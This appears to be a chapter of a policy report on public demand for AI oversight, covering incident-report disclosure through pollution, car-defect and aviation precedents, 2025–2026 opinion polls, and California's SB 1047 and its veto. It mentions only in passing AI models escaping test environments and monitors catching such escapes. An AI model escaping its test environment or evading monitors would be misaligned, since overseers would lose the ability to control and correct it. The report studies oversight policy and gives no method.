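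The table divides the cost into invented but plausible parts, and shows what each kind of record would save.

| Task | No records | Anonymised annual total | Named incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish that failures happen | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Find out which company and model | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Find out what went wrong | $180,000 | $180,000 | $0 |
| Check the account and write it up | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
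| Total | $400,000 | $380,000 | $50,000 |

An anonymised total might state that developers reported 37 incidents last year. This would save the watchdog only the cheapest task, since it gives no company, date or cause to start from. The group might also conclude from the total that failures are more common than it thought. But even if it doubled its estimate of the chance of success to 10%, the search would be worth $200,000, far less than its $380,000 cost. The chance would have to reach 19% to cover that cost.

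If a report gives only an industry-wide total of 37 incidents, every developer can hint that they happened at another company, and a careful company that had none gets no credit. When a report names the companies involved, customers, investors and legislators know whom to question.

Some people do not know they have been harmed until they read about someone else. For example, a scheduling program built on a frontier developer's model might send two buses from Gail's depot in Toledo to the wrong school, and Gail might assume she typed something wrong. If she hears that the developer has reported the same fault in forty other districts, she learns that the mistake was not hers and that there are forty other dispatchers she can talk to. She has moved from Olson's latent group, where nobody notices one more member, towards a small group with a shared grievance.

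Records also help people sue. American federal courts dismiss a claim unless it states enough specific facts to be plausible, and plaintiffs normally get a company's internal documents only after their claim passes this test. Someone who needs the documents to find the facts therefore may not get that far. An incident report can supply enough facts for the claim to proceed. If it describes an earlier failure of the same kind, it is also evidence that the company knew of the danger.

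Publishing a record can also show people that others know about a fault, which a private letter to each dispatcher would not do. Suppose each of the forty dispatchers would sign a joint complaint only if she expected at least twenty others to sign, because a complaint from three people would just annoy her employer. If each learns of the fault privately, none can tell whether the others know, and perhaps nobody signs. If the fault is on the evening news, each knows that the others have probably heard about it, and that they know she has. Game theorists call this common knowledge. A report on an obscure government web page does not create it, even though anyone could read the report. Common knowledge helps people who are willing to act if others do, but it does not prevent free riding. Someone who sees that thousands of others know may feel even more comfortable leaving the work to them.

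### The Toxics Release Inventory

Researchers have studied these effects most closely for the Toxics Release Inventory, a US register of chemical pollution. In December 1984, a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant's majority owner, Union Carbide, made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, and a leak there the following summer sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Americans living near chemical plants wanted to know what the plants stored and released. In 1986 Congress passed a right-to-know law that created the inventory and required factories to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release.

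The law relied on publishing pollution figures and set no new limits on pollution. The figures were listed by plant and chemical, so people could compare plants. Some managers reacted before the figures were public. In 1988 Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%, a year before the Environmental Protection Agency published the first national figures.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the first release of the US Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about firms that had reported more pollution. Shares in the reporting firms also fell by more than wider market movements could explain, with an average loss of $4.1 million in market value on the day of the release. Investors had evidently learned something from the data, and may have expected lawsuits, new rules or angry neighbours, but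 the fall in share prices doesn't show which of these concerned them.

*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose shares had fallen furthest later cut their emissions by more than other firms in the same industries. This comparison rules out the explanation that whole industries were getting cleaner, but not that a firm with an exceptionally bad first year would have improved anyway. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) credited the Toxics Release Inventory with a significant voluntary fall in releases. Reported releases fell by roughly 40% between 1988 and 1999.

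It is unclear how much of that fall the inventory caused. Factories were also installing equipment to meet ordinary pollution rules, and the same equipment can capture toxic chemicals. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui matched the inventory to census data on individual oil refineries and used differences between states to separate the two causes. The results suggested that some of the reductions may have been a by-product of the ordinary pollution rules.

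Some of the reported reductions may also not have happened. Companies write their own entries, and the law lets them estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report less pollution by changing how it calculates the figure. In 2006 Hamilton and the political scientist Scott de Marchi compared the reported figures with readings from air-quality monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. The same problem would arise with AI incident reports, and it would be harder to detect because outsiders have no equivalent of air-quality monitors to check the reports against.

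The evidence is strong that the emissions figures reached journalists and investors, but weaker that they reduced pollution. It also suggests that someone had to pass the figures on for them to have an effect. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and released less. All the plants filed the same forms, so access to the records alone cannot explain the difference. Environmental campaigners also made the figures easier to use by launching a website in 1998 where people could look up polluters by postcode.

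Investors reacted to toxic-release data less consistently than Hamilton's result might suggest. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compares three heavily polluting industries and reports that share prices reacted differently in each. A frontier developer's investors might even welcome an incident that showed how capable its model was.

### Car defects and the data regulators kept

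Congress chose a less open system for car defects. Before 2000, manufacturers didn't have to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) much until they had decided on a recall. According to NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007), this was partly why the agency missed the defects in Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers, and many people died before it opened an investigation. A law passed in November 2000 required an early-warning system. Larger manufacturers now send NHTSA quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, property damage, customer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of problems from a company's own staff, its dealers and fleet owners).

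In 2003 NHTSA decided to keep the complaints, warranty claims and field reports confidential, and the consumer group Public Citizen sued. A tyre-industry association joined the case, arguing that the law barred the agency from releasing almost any of the data. In 2006 a district court rejected that argument and ruled that NHTSA could declare whole categories confidential but had not given the public a proper chance to comment first (NHTSA, 2008). After a new consultation, the agency adopted much the same rule in 2007. In 2008 an appeals court confirmed that the law gave the data no blanket exemption from disclosure (FindLaw, *Pub. Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Mfrs. Ass'n*, 2008).

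Both sides had a point about what publication would achieve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Accident data to be released*, the tyre makers said that the system worked without publication, since NHTSA had already used its own analysis to obtain several recalls, and that the public might misread unverified figures. A filing on the Center for Auto Safety's website argued that outsiders needed the data to hold the regulator accountable as well as the companies, because NHTSA's own files had contained evidence of the Firestone hazard.

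The public can see reports of deaths and injuries, without the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, unless a manufacturer successfully argues for withholding a particular report. Only NHTSA sees the counts of complaints and warranty claims. Drivers often complain about a fault, or take the car in for repair, before anyone dies of it, so NHTSA gets earlier warnings than the public does.

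Faulty ignition switches in millions of General Motors (GM) cars could shut off, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. According to Just Auto, the recalled models were involved in at least 23 fatal crashes after GM's engineers discussed the problem in May 2009, and GM reported the crashes to NHTSA through the early-warning system. But the father of Amy Kosilla, who died in one of the cars in 2010, says GM told him there was nothing to it when he sent the company the paperwork. The Transportation Department later admitted that NHTSA had failed to pay attention to signs of the defect, according to Public Citizen's blog.

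It took a lawsuit to show why the car failed, because a short entry recording a death and the part someone blamed for it does not explain the cause. An engineer working for another dead driver's family compared the ignition switch from her car with a new replacement and saw that GM had quietly changed the part. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), a U.S. House hearing record, includes a newspaper account of the discovery. The case is evidence against relying on a regulator to read records that nobody else can see, and also against expecting much from a public record that leaves out the cause.

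### The case for confidentiality

The best argument for keeping some safety records from the public comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

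The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has spread warnings about safety problems since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, agrees not to use the reports against the people who file them. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

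People tell the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) things they would otherwise keep to themselves. An AI engineer who switched off a monitor by mistake might also report it to a similar system, and the public would be safer if other laboratories heard about it. But the ASRS protects the person who reports an event while publishing what happened, so it is a weak argument for keeping whole incident reports secret. It also works alongside the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and publishes reports that name the airline. AI incidents could be handled the same way, with confidential reporting for near misses and public reports that name the company for serious failures.

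Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of airliners fly similar routes, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a few technical details may be enough to identify one of them. An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System might have to publish less detail or wait longer before publishing. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports would also be a poor measure of how often incidents happen.

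Companies that are legally required to report can still investigate less and record less. NHTSA argued that publishing complaint counts would leave it with less complete information. A carmaker that expects the press to report complaints about its cars has a reason to make complaining difficult. Similarly, an AI developer that must publish every escape its monitors catch has a reason to install fewer monitors. This is a serious drawback of disclosure, and a law can reduce it only by also requiring companies to look for failures.

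The risk that a detailed account of an incident will help attackers is easier to manage. Software companies commonly publish details of security flaws after they have had time to fix them. A delay of some months would be enough for many AI incidents, though not for those involving a weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

Companies have both good and bad reasons for claiming that records are trade secrets. Tyre makers told NHTSA that a rival who saw their production figures could quickly change its own output to take their customers. That would do them real harm, and the public loses little by not seeing the figures. Carmakers also objected to releasing complaint counts, because people could use them to compare the quality of different models. Car buyers would want that comparison, and part of the competitive harm carmakers feared was that customers would learn which cars were worse.

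The law gave NHTSA no way to weigh the public benefit of publishing information against the competitive harm to a company. Under the test that courts then applied, the agency could treat information as confidential if publishing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court made withholding even easier by dropping the requirement to show substantial harm. Whether an AI incident report is public therefore depends heavily on what the reporting law provides, and California's SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests.

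### When publication informs and when it overwhelms

Even if all of NHTSA's data had been released, there would have been too much for people to read. Between 2004 and 2006, about 60 makers of cars and other light vehicles sent it figures covering nearly 163 million warranty claims and 9.5 million complaints, along with more than half a million field-report documents. NHTSA found that most of the complaint data gave no sign of a defect, though some had helped. At two minutes a document, half a million field reports would take one person about eight years of full-time work to read. Language models can now do much of that first reading, so large releases are more useful than they were in 2007, but the models still can't recover a cause that the company left out.

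Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when the politicians who oversee them receive information that is crude compared with what is being regulated. A regulator will learn to be too cautious if legislators hear only about AI models that did harm and never about useful models that its caution delayed, and too lenient if they hear only from companies whose products it delayed.

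Short reports can work well when they reach the right people. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and rule violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations by between 30% and 44% as a result. Few households can change their water company, and many probably threw the report away. The suppliers' managers may have improved the water to avoid sending out a bad report.

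Warnings become less effective when they are everywhere. A law that California voters passed in 1986 requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A sign costs almost nothing and a missing one can bring a lawsuit, so businesses put up signs whether or not the risk is worth mentioning. Californians now walk past them in car parks, hotels and coffee shops. If AI developers had to publish an alert for every minor malfunction, they would also have reason to report everything in the same language, which would make an important report hard to distinguish from the rest.

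People also respond most to large problems close to them. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland studied house prices after the government added industries to the Toxics Release Inventory in 1998 and published their first figures in 2000. News coverage of the figures lowered home prices only within half a mile of plants that had reported more than 100 tons of releases. A model's escape from a test environment has no equivalent group of nearby residents to respond to it.

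## What surveys show: wide support, lower priority

People seem to respond to warnings about AI much as homebuyers responded to pollution figures, which affected them only when a plant was large and close by. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to act. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and warnings about human extinction did worst.

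### Which worries move people

The Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, had already surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They worried more when the question linked AI to their own lives, with 60% concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

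The message test followed on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. The aim was to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest average score. The paper's abstract ranks it last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

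This method ranks messages, so one has to come first even if none would lead anyone to act. Gail could throw away all 18 letters and still say the one about dispatchers losing their jobs was the most persuasive. The foundation's focus groups give some reason to expect this. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

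Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public should be mobilised, and conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. The test did not cover whether talking about everyday harms creates that broader demand. Someone who signs a petition about jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, and have no interest in whether a developer reports its security failures.

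Economic worries also come first in other polls, though by 2026 the difference was smaller on some questions. Voters who were asked to choose leaned towards economic disruption over loss of human control as the greater worry, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which is much closer to what safety testers check than job losses are.

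### Support hardly moved during 2026

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people twice in 2026, so its results are one of the better measures of change in opinion on AI regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports responses from 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% answered "too little" in the first wave and 68% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans gave that answer. The only large change among the repeated questions was a 12-point rise in opposition to building data centres locally.

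The second wave ended before September, when a series of resignations and warnings from AI developers' staff drew much more public attention to the risks. The nearest before-and-after comparison is between two polls that asked about the pace of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said it was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

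Those figures are almost identical, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC results picked a side. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's figure would be 75%. The comparison therefore gives no sign of a rise, and it isn't good enough to show a fall. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier surveys in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and warned about this problem, because small differences in terminology can change the answers a great deal. They knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI.

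Their review also shows that support for regulation predates the present alarm. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, 66% of Americans in one survey disagreed that AI regulation was "not needed", up from 57% in 2020, though few of them can have had much experience of the technology. General attitudes to AI have fluctuated since then. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, so this year's rise mostly reversed the earlier fall.

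Supporters of regulation often want the technology as well. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They wanted to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Pew's February survey found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Many of these users, like Gail with her scheduling program, may therefore hesitate to support rules that would delay the next product.

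### Whom people would trust to do the checking

Most of these polls asked about regulation in general, but one by RAND, a research institute, asked about monitoring. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults and found very strong support for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. They then asked whom people would trust to manage such systems: a single company, the American government, another country's government, a partnership between several countries, a partnership between government and business, or no overseer at all. Respondents preferred the two partnerships, which surprised the researchers because the same people had said that American dominance in AI was very important.

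Voters split over who should oversee AI when a poll doesn't offer partnerships as an option. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a survey of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Eight in ten of the same voters favoured a careful approach to AI development. A campaigner with a bill has to name an overseer, and on these figures less than a third of voters would prefer whichever one the bill named.

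One reason for the split is that people don't much trust any of the possible overseers. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans were, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The AP-NORC poll found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. This distrust may also explain the preference for partnerships, since each partner can monitor the other.

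Distrust is a reason for weak demand separate from free riding. In the earlier example, a $10 gift to a campaign for a monitoring law was worth $200 to the public, so it made sense for anyone who valued a stranger's dollar at no less than a twentieth of their own. If the giver thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that an agency would enforce the law properly, and that the law is otherwise useless, the gift's expected value to the public falls to $50. Giving then makes sense only if they value a stranger's dollar at no less than a fifth of their own. Someone who cares a great deal about AI and is fairly generous could still reasonably decide not to give.

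It can also make people feel that nothing they do will matter. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, expected self-driving trucks to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Published audit reports could reduce this feeling if they showed an overseer finding problems and a company fixing them, but could strengthen it if they showed the same problems year after year.

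### Why polls disagree about how much AI matters

People can support oversight without considering it a priority, so polls that make them weigh AI against other issues are more useful for judging demand. Three such polls from the autumn of 2026 gave very different results. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, people name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated a list of issues. The third is the national exit poll, whose results appear in Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026).

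| Source | Question | Date | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | What is the most important problem facing the country? | September | 1% named advances in computers or technology |
| Pew Research Center | How important is each of 16 issues to your vote? | Published 8 October | 44% "very important", 11th of 16 |
| Townhall | How much of a factor was each of five issues in your vote? | November | 56% "crucial" or "major", last of five |

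The exit poll was by far the largest. The research firm SSRS carried it out for the Associated Press and six television news organisations. According to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews by phone and online from late October, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states on election day. The results for the five issues come from 79,668 voters. On AI, 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major". Those two answers together came to 89% for the cost of living and 90% for government corruption.

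Outlets disagree about how the poll worded its AI item. Townhall reprints a list, posted by a journalist on election night, that labels it "AI & data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. CBS co-sponsored the poll, so its description is more reliable. If it is right, the 56% that the law firm Crowell & Moring cited as a sign of interest in AI policy was about data centres. People who object to data centres mostly do so for reasons other than the AI models they run. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

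Even with the broader wording, a factor question makes every issue look important, because people can say yes to all of them. The five percentages in the exit poll add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. If 89% named the cost of living and 56% named AI, at least 45% named both, and at most 11% named AI but not the cost of living.

Questions that allow only one answer have the opposite fault. CBS News (2026) reports that the economy came first and the state of democracy second when the exit poll asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list. In Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 33% chose the cost of living as the biggest issue facing the country, and AI was not among the seven most common answers. But if both candidates promise to bring prices down, a voter who cares most about prices may choose between them based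 on something else. That voter's second or third issue can therefore decide their vote, but it won't appear in the results of a pick-one question.

Pew's ratings fall in between, and voters considered AI more important than its 11th place suggests. More of them called AI very important than said the same of environment and climate policy (41%), a cause with large, long-established organisations behind it. Support for treating AI as very important was also more evenly spread across the parties. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important and 66% the environment. Among supporters of Republican candidates, the figures were 34% and 15%. However, AI is perhaps a defining cause for fewer people.

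None of these questions measures demand for monitoring developers. Gail could have called AI data centres a major factor because of her electricity bill, and still voted against audits without knowing it. An importance rating also doesn't show which side a person is on. A builder who hopes to work on a data centre and a neighbour who wants to stop it can both call the issue crucial. A better test would offer people two candidates, one who promises independent audits and one who promises something else they want, such as a tax cut, and vary the size of the cut to see how large it has to be before they switch.

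### Whether more attention would help

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that advocates of stricter oversight would usually be mistaken to try to make AI a higher priority for voters. AI's effects spread through the economy in ways that are hard to trace, so once an issue such as job losses becomes prominent, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it. Politicians will attach AI to causes they already support. Whether a bill passes will then depend much more on how voters feel about prices or big business than on whether the bill is any good.

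Leicht's main example is Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez taking up AI safety. He thinks they were always going to turn against AI companies, because that fits their case against corporate power, and that their proposal was incoherent. He would keep public attention away from policies that could do more harm than good if they were slightly wrong, and he thinks frontier safety rules may be among them. He accepts that some things, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, are impossible without public pressure. Pressure also works well for stopping bills, since people who agree on nothing else can agree to oppose one.

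Trippenbach and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that established interests decide when the public isn't paying attention, and that in the United States those interests favour faster development with few rules. Culpepper's work on quiet politics supports them on this point, and on Callander's account of a growing industry, delay also has disadvantages. Leicht answers that developers should compromise early, or they will face something much worse from an angry public later. That may be true, but it makes his quiet negotiations depend on the threat of public anger. If developers believe that voters will never act on AI, they have little reason to compromise.

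He acknowledges the democratic objection that he wants to delay the public's say. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to find a solution first, and that voters can then judge them on their record. This is a reasonable answer for most policies, but it is weaker for oversight of AI developers because so much of the record is confidential. Voters can't judge whether officials made good use of incident reports if they never learn what the reports contained.

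Leicht's warning about precision applies less to monitoring than to most AI rules, because a badly written reporting law will more often produce unused paperwork than the serious damage a badly written ban on training models could do. Public pressure seems worth its risks as a way to get a reporting law passed. It will not help much with details such as what counts as an incident or who may read the report, where developers can expect to get their way most often when nobody is paying attention.

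### How much of the weak-demand premise survives

In 2026, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, so Americans are not indifferent to it, and candidates have good reason to have a position. Most of the public has wanted more regulation for years. It is harder to say how much salience rose during the year, because few pollsters asked the same question before and after. Gallup did, and the share of respondents who mentioned technology rose from under 0.5% in the early summer to 1%, or about ten people in a typical sample of 1,000, in August and September.

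Every survey that compared AI with other issues found that it ranked well below the cost of living and was rarely people's top concern. This finding matters most for Culpepper's argument because he defines salience by comparison with other issues. Ignoring AI was riskier for a legislator in 2026 than in 2025, but much less risky than ignoring prices.

The surveys establish that people widely approve of oversight, which is half of the prediction that approval will far exceed action. They also suggest that people hold back because they doubt the overseers, as well as because they are tempted to leave the work to others. The surveys don't show whether people will put any time, effort or money into getting developers monitored, so evidence about action has to come from what people did when there was a bill to support or oppose.

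## Two legislative fights: California's SB 1047 and the federal moratorium on state AI laws

In August 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Republican leaders in Congress and some of the largest technology companies then wanted a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July 2025.

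### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to protect a model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether staff were following it, all before training began. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The same rules applied when the company used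 the model internally for anything except training and testing. Outsiders find this internal use the hardest activity to check.

From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance once a year. The developer would have had to publish the report, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety or trade secrets or to comply with confidentiality law. The state attorney general could have asked for the full version. Developers would also have had to tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours, but the bill did not require anyone to publish those reports. Campaigners would therefore have had a yearly account of each company's conduct, but much less information about particular failures.

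The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds.

### How the wording moved the polls

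In the summer of 2024, the share of voters who supported SB 1047 depended heavily on who paid for the poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), conducted for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, reported 28% support. Before asking for their view, Rosenblatt's firm told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". It did not mention the bill's $100 million threshold. An article in The American Prospect that was sympathetic to the bill said this threshold was higher than the estimated cost of any known model at the time.

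A group behind the bill commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which found 78% support. The question described safety tests and biological weapons but gave no argument against the bill. YouGov also weighted its sample by US census region, so it seems to have polled the whole country, not just California. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, included arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). In September it agreed the wording with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, for its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

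| Poll (2024) | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, August | Arguments against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Both sides, in wording agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |
| YouGov, September | A favourable description only | 78% | 12% |

The poll written with Ball is the most trustworthy, and it shows that support was easily weakened. Respondents backed the bill by 37 points after a short description. The lead fell to 26 points when the pollster asked whose arguments they agreed with more, and to 15 when they learned which well-known people and organisations were on each side. These figures are not strictly comparable because the questions differ. But a real campaign gives voters names and arguments, so the supporters' advantage was probably closer to 15 points than to the 66 in the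 YouGov poll.

None of these pollsters asked what people would do about the bill, and AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues because its effects had so far been moderate.

### Who lobbied on each side

SB 1047's co-sponsors included Economic Security California and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The Service Employees International Union in California supported it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, endorsed it in the last week of August. Anthropic got several amendments and then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but stopped just short of endorsing it.

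Most of the industry opposed SB 1047. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Meta and prominent AI researchers among the opponents. According to The American Prospect, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's Covid rules, and the startup investor Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist. Trade and policy groups urged Newsom to veto the bill in a joint letter, which Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced on the day of the Assembly vote.

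The lobbying did not persuade the legislature. The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 to 1, and the Assembly approved the bill by 41 to 9 in its initial count. Opponents then needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. California's legislators have not overridden a veto in more than forty years, so they could vote for a popular bill knowing that the governor would decide whether it became law.

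In a letter of 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the move rare. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day. These interventions made a veto easier, because Newsom now had senior Democrats behind him if he went against his own party's legislators.

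The American Prospect added up donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna from the largest contributors over each member's career. AI companies and investors, together with software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill, accounted for $4.2 million, nearly half the total. That figure is less damning than it sounds because it includes gifts from the companies' employees, who live and vote in Silicon Valley, parts of which all three members represented. The members would have had reason to listen to these employees even without the donations, so the influence of money can't be separated here from that of workers' votes, both of which Callander lists as sources of industry power.

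The members also argued that a company cannot control what people do with its model after publishing the weights, and that expecting it to do so was unreasonable, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The bill required reasonable care, not complete control, and its shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer still controlled. Even so, a cautious company lawyer might have advised against publishing weights at all.

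### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill targeted the wrong models. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted.

Governor Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, when small, specialised ones might turn out just as dangerous. His objection had some merit, because no regulator could have extended the law to a cheaper model, however dangerous. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million cost condition would have stayed in the statute. Still, the usual remedy for a law that covers too little is to widen it, and the startups and investors who had lobbied for the veto almost certainly did not want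 a law that also covered small models.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. A large model that sorts emails, he said, would face the same standards as one that helps run a power grid. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) had similarly argued that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. This objection is much more fundamental than the one about size, because it applies to almost any monitoring of developers. A thief can steal a model's weights, or an internal model can damage the company's own systems, before any customer has used the model.

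Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren used much the same words when she welcomed the veto (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). But the developers held most of the evidence about their models, and the bill's audits, stored test results and 72-hour incident reports would have given officials some of it. Kwon and Casper describe this circular problem, in which nobody can get the information that would justify oversight until oversight exists.

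### Lobbying or a faulty bill?

The size threshold does not seem to have decided Newsom's veto of SB 1047, since a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. The industry had been fighting over how much the law demanded of developers, and SB 53 demanded less because it left out the yearly audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

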